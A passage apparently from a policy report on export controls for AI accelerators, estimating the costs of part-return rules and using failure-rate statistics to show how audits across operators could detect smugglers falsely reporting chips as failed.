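Two-person approval works best if the two people have different employers. The tachograph frauds suggest that a second signature from the same workshop may add little. The workshop could give one approval and the manufacturer the other, with the export authority also approving large batches.

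The return requirement would be expensive if operators had to leave a slot empty until the old accelerator reached the manufacturer. Five days of lost use at $3 an hour costs $360 per repair, or about $1.1 million a year for the fleet. Delayed activation avoids most of this cost because the replacement can start computing at once, though its record becomes valid only when the old accelerator arrives. If that takes a week on average, about 58 replacements will be awaiting validation at any time, and customers who require attestation will have to use other accelerators.

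Limits and audits depend on knowing the normal failure rate. At a rate of 3% a year, a site with 1,000 accelerators would average 30 replacements annually. Even if that average never changed, the yearly count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). A limit of 47, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely penalise an honest site, but it would let a smuggler falsely report about 16 accelerators as failed in a typical year, or 1,600 across 100 such sites.

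False reports are much harder to hide when all 100 sites are examined together. The operator would expect 3,000 replacements with a standard deviation of about 55, so an excess of more than 165 would stand out. This calculation overstates how well the audit would work, because real failure rates change. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's training job but had fallen to fourth by the time of Salpekar and colleagues' figures. Problems with devices on PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, rose from negligible to 18%. *Leto* cites another study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. An auditor who misjudged the normal rate by 10% could miss another 300 false reports.

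A site's failure rate is best compared with the rates of other operators using the same accelerator model at about the same age. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta already tracks a hardware-swap rate for both its NVIDIA and AMD fleets. An export authority would need such figures from several operators, preferably with the manufacturer's count of returned parts. A site that reports an ordinary number of failures but returns unusually few accelerators deserves inspection sooner than one that reports many failures and returns all the failed parts.
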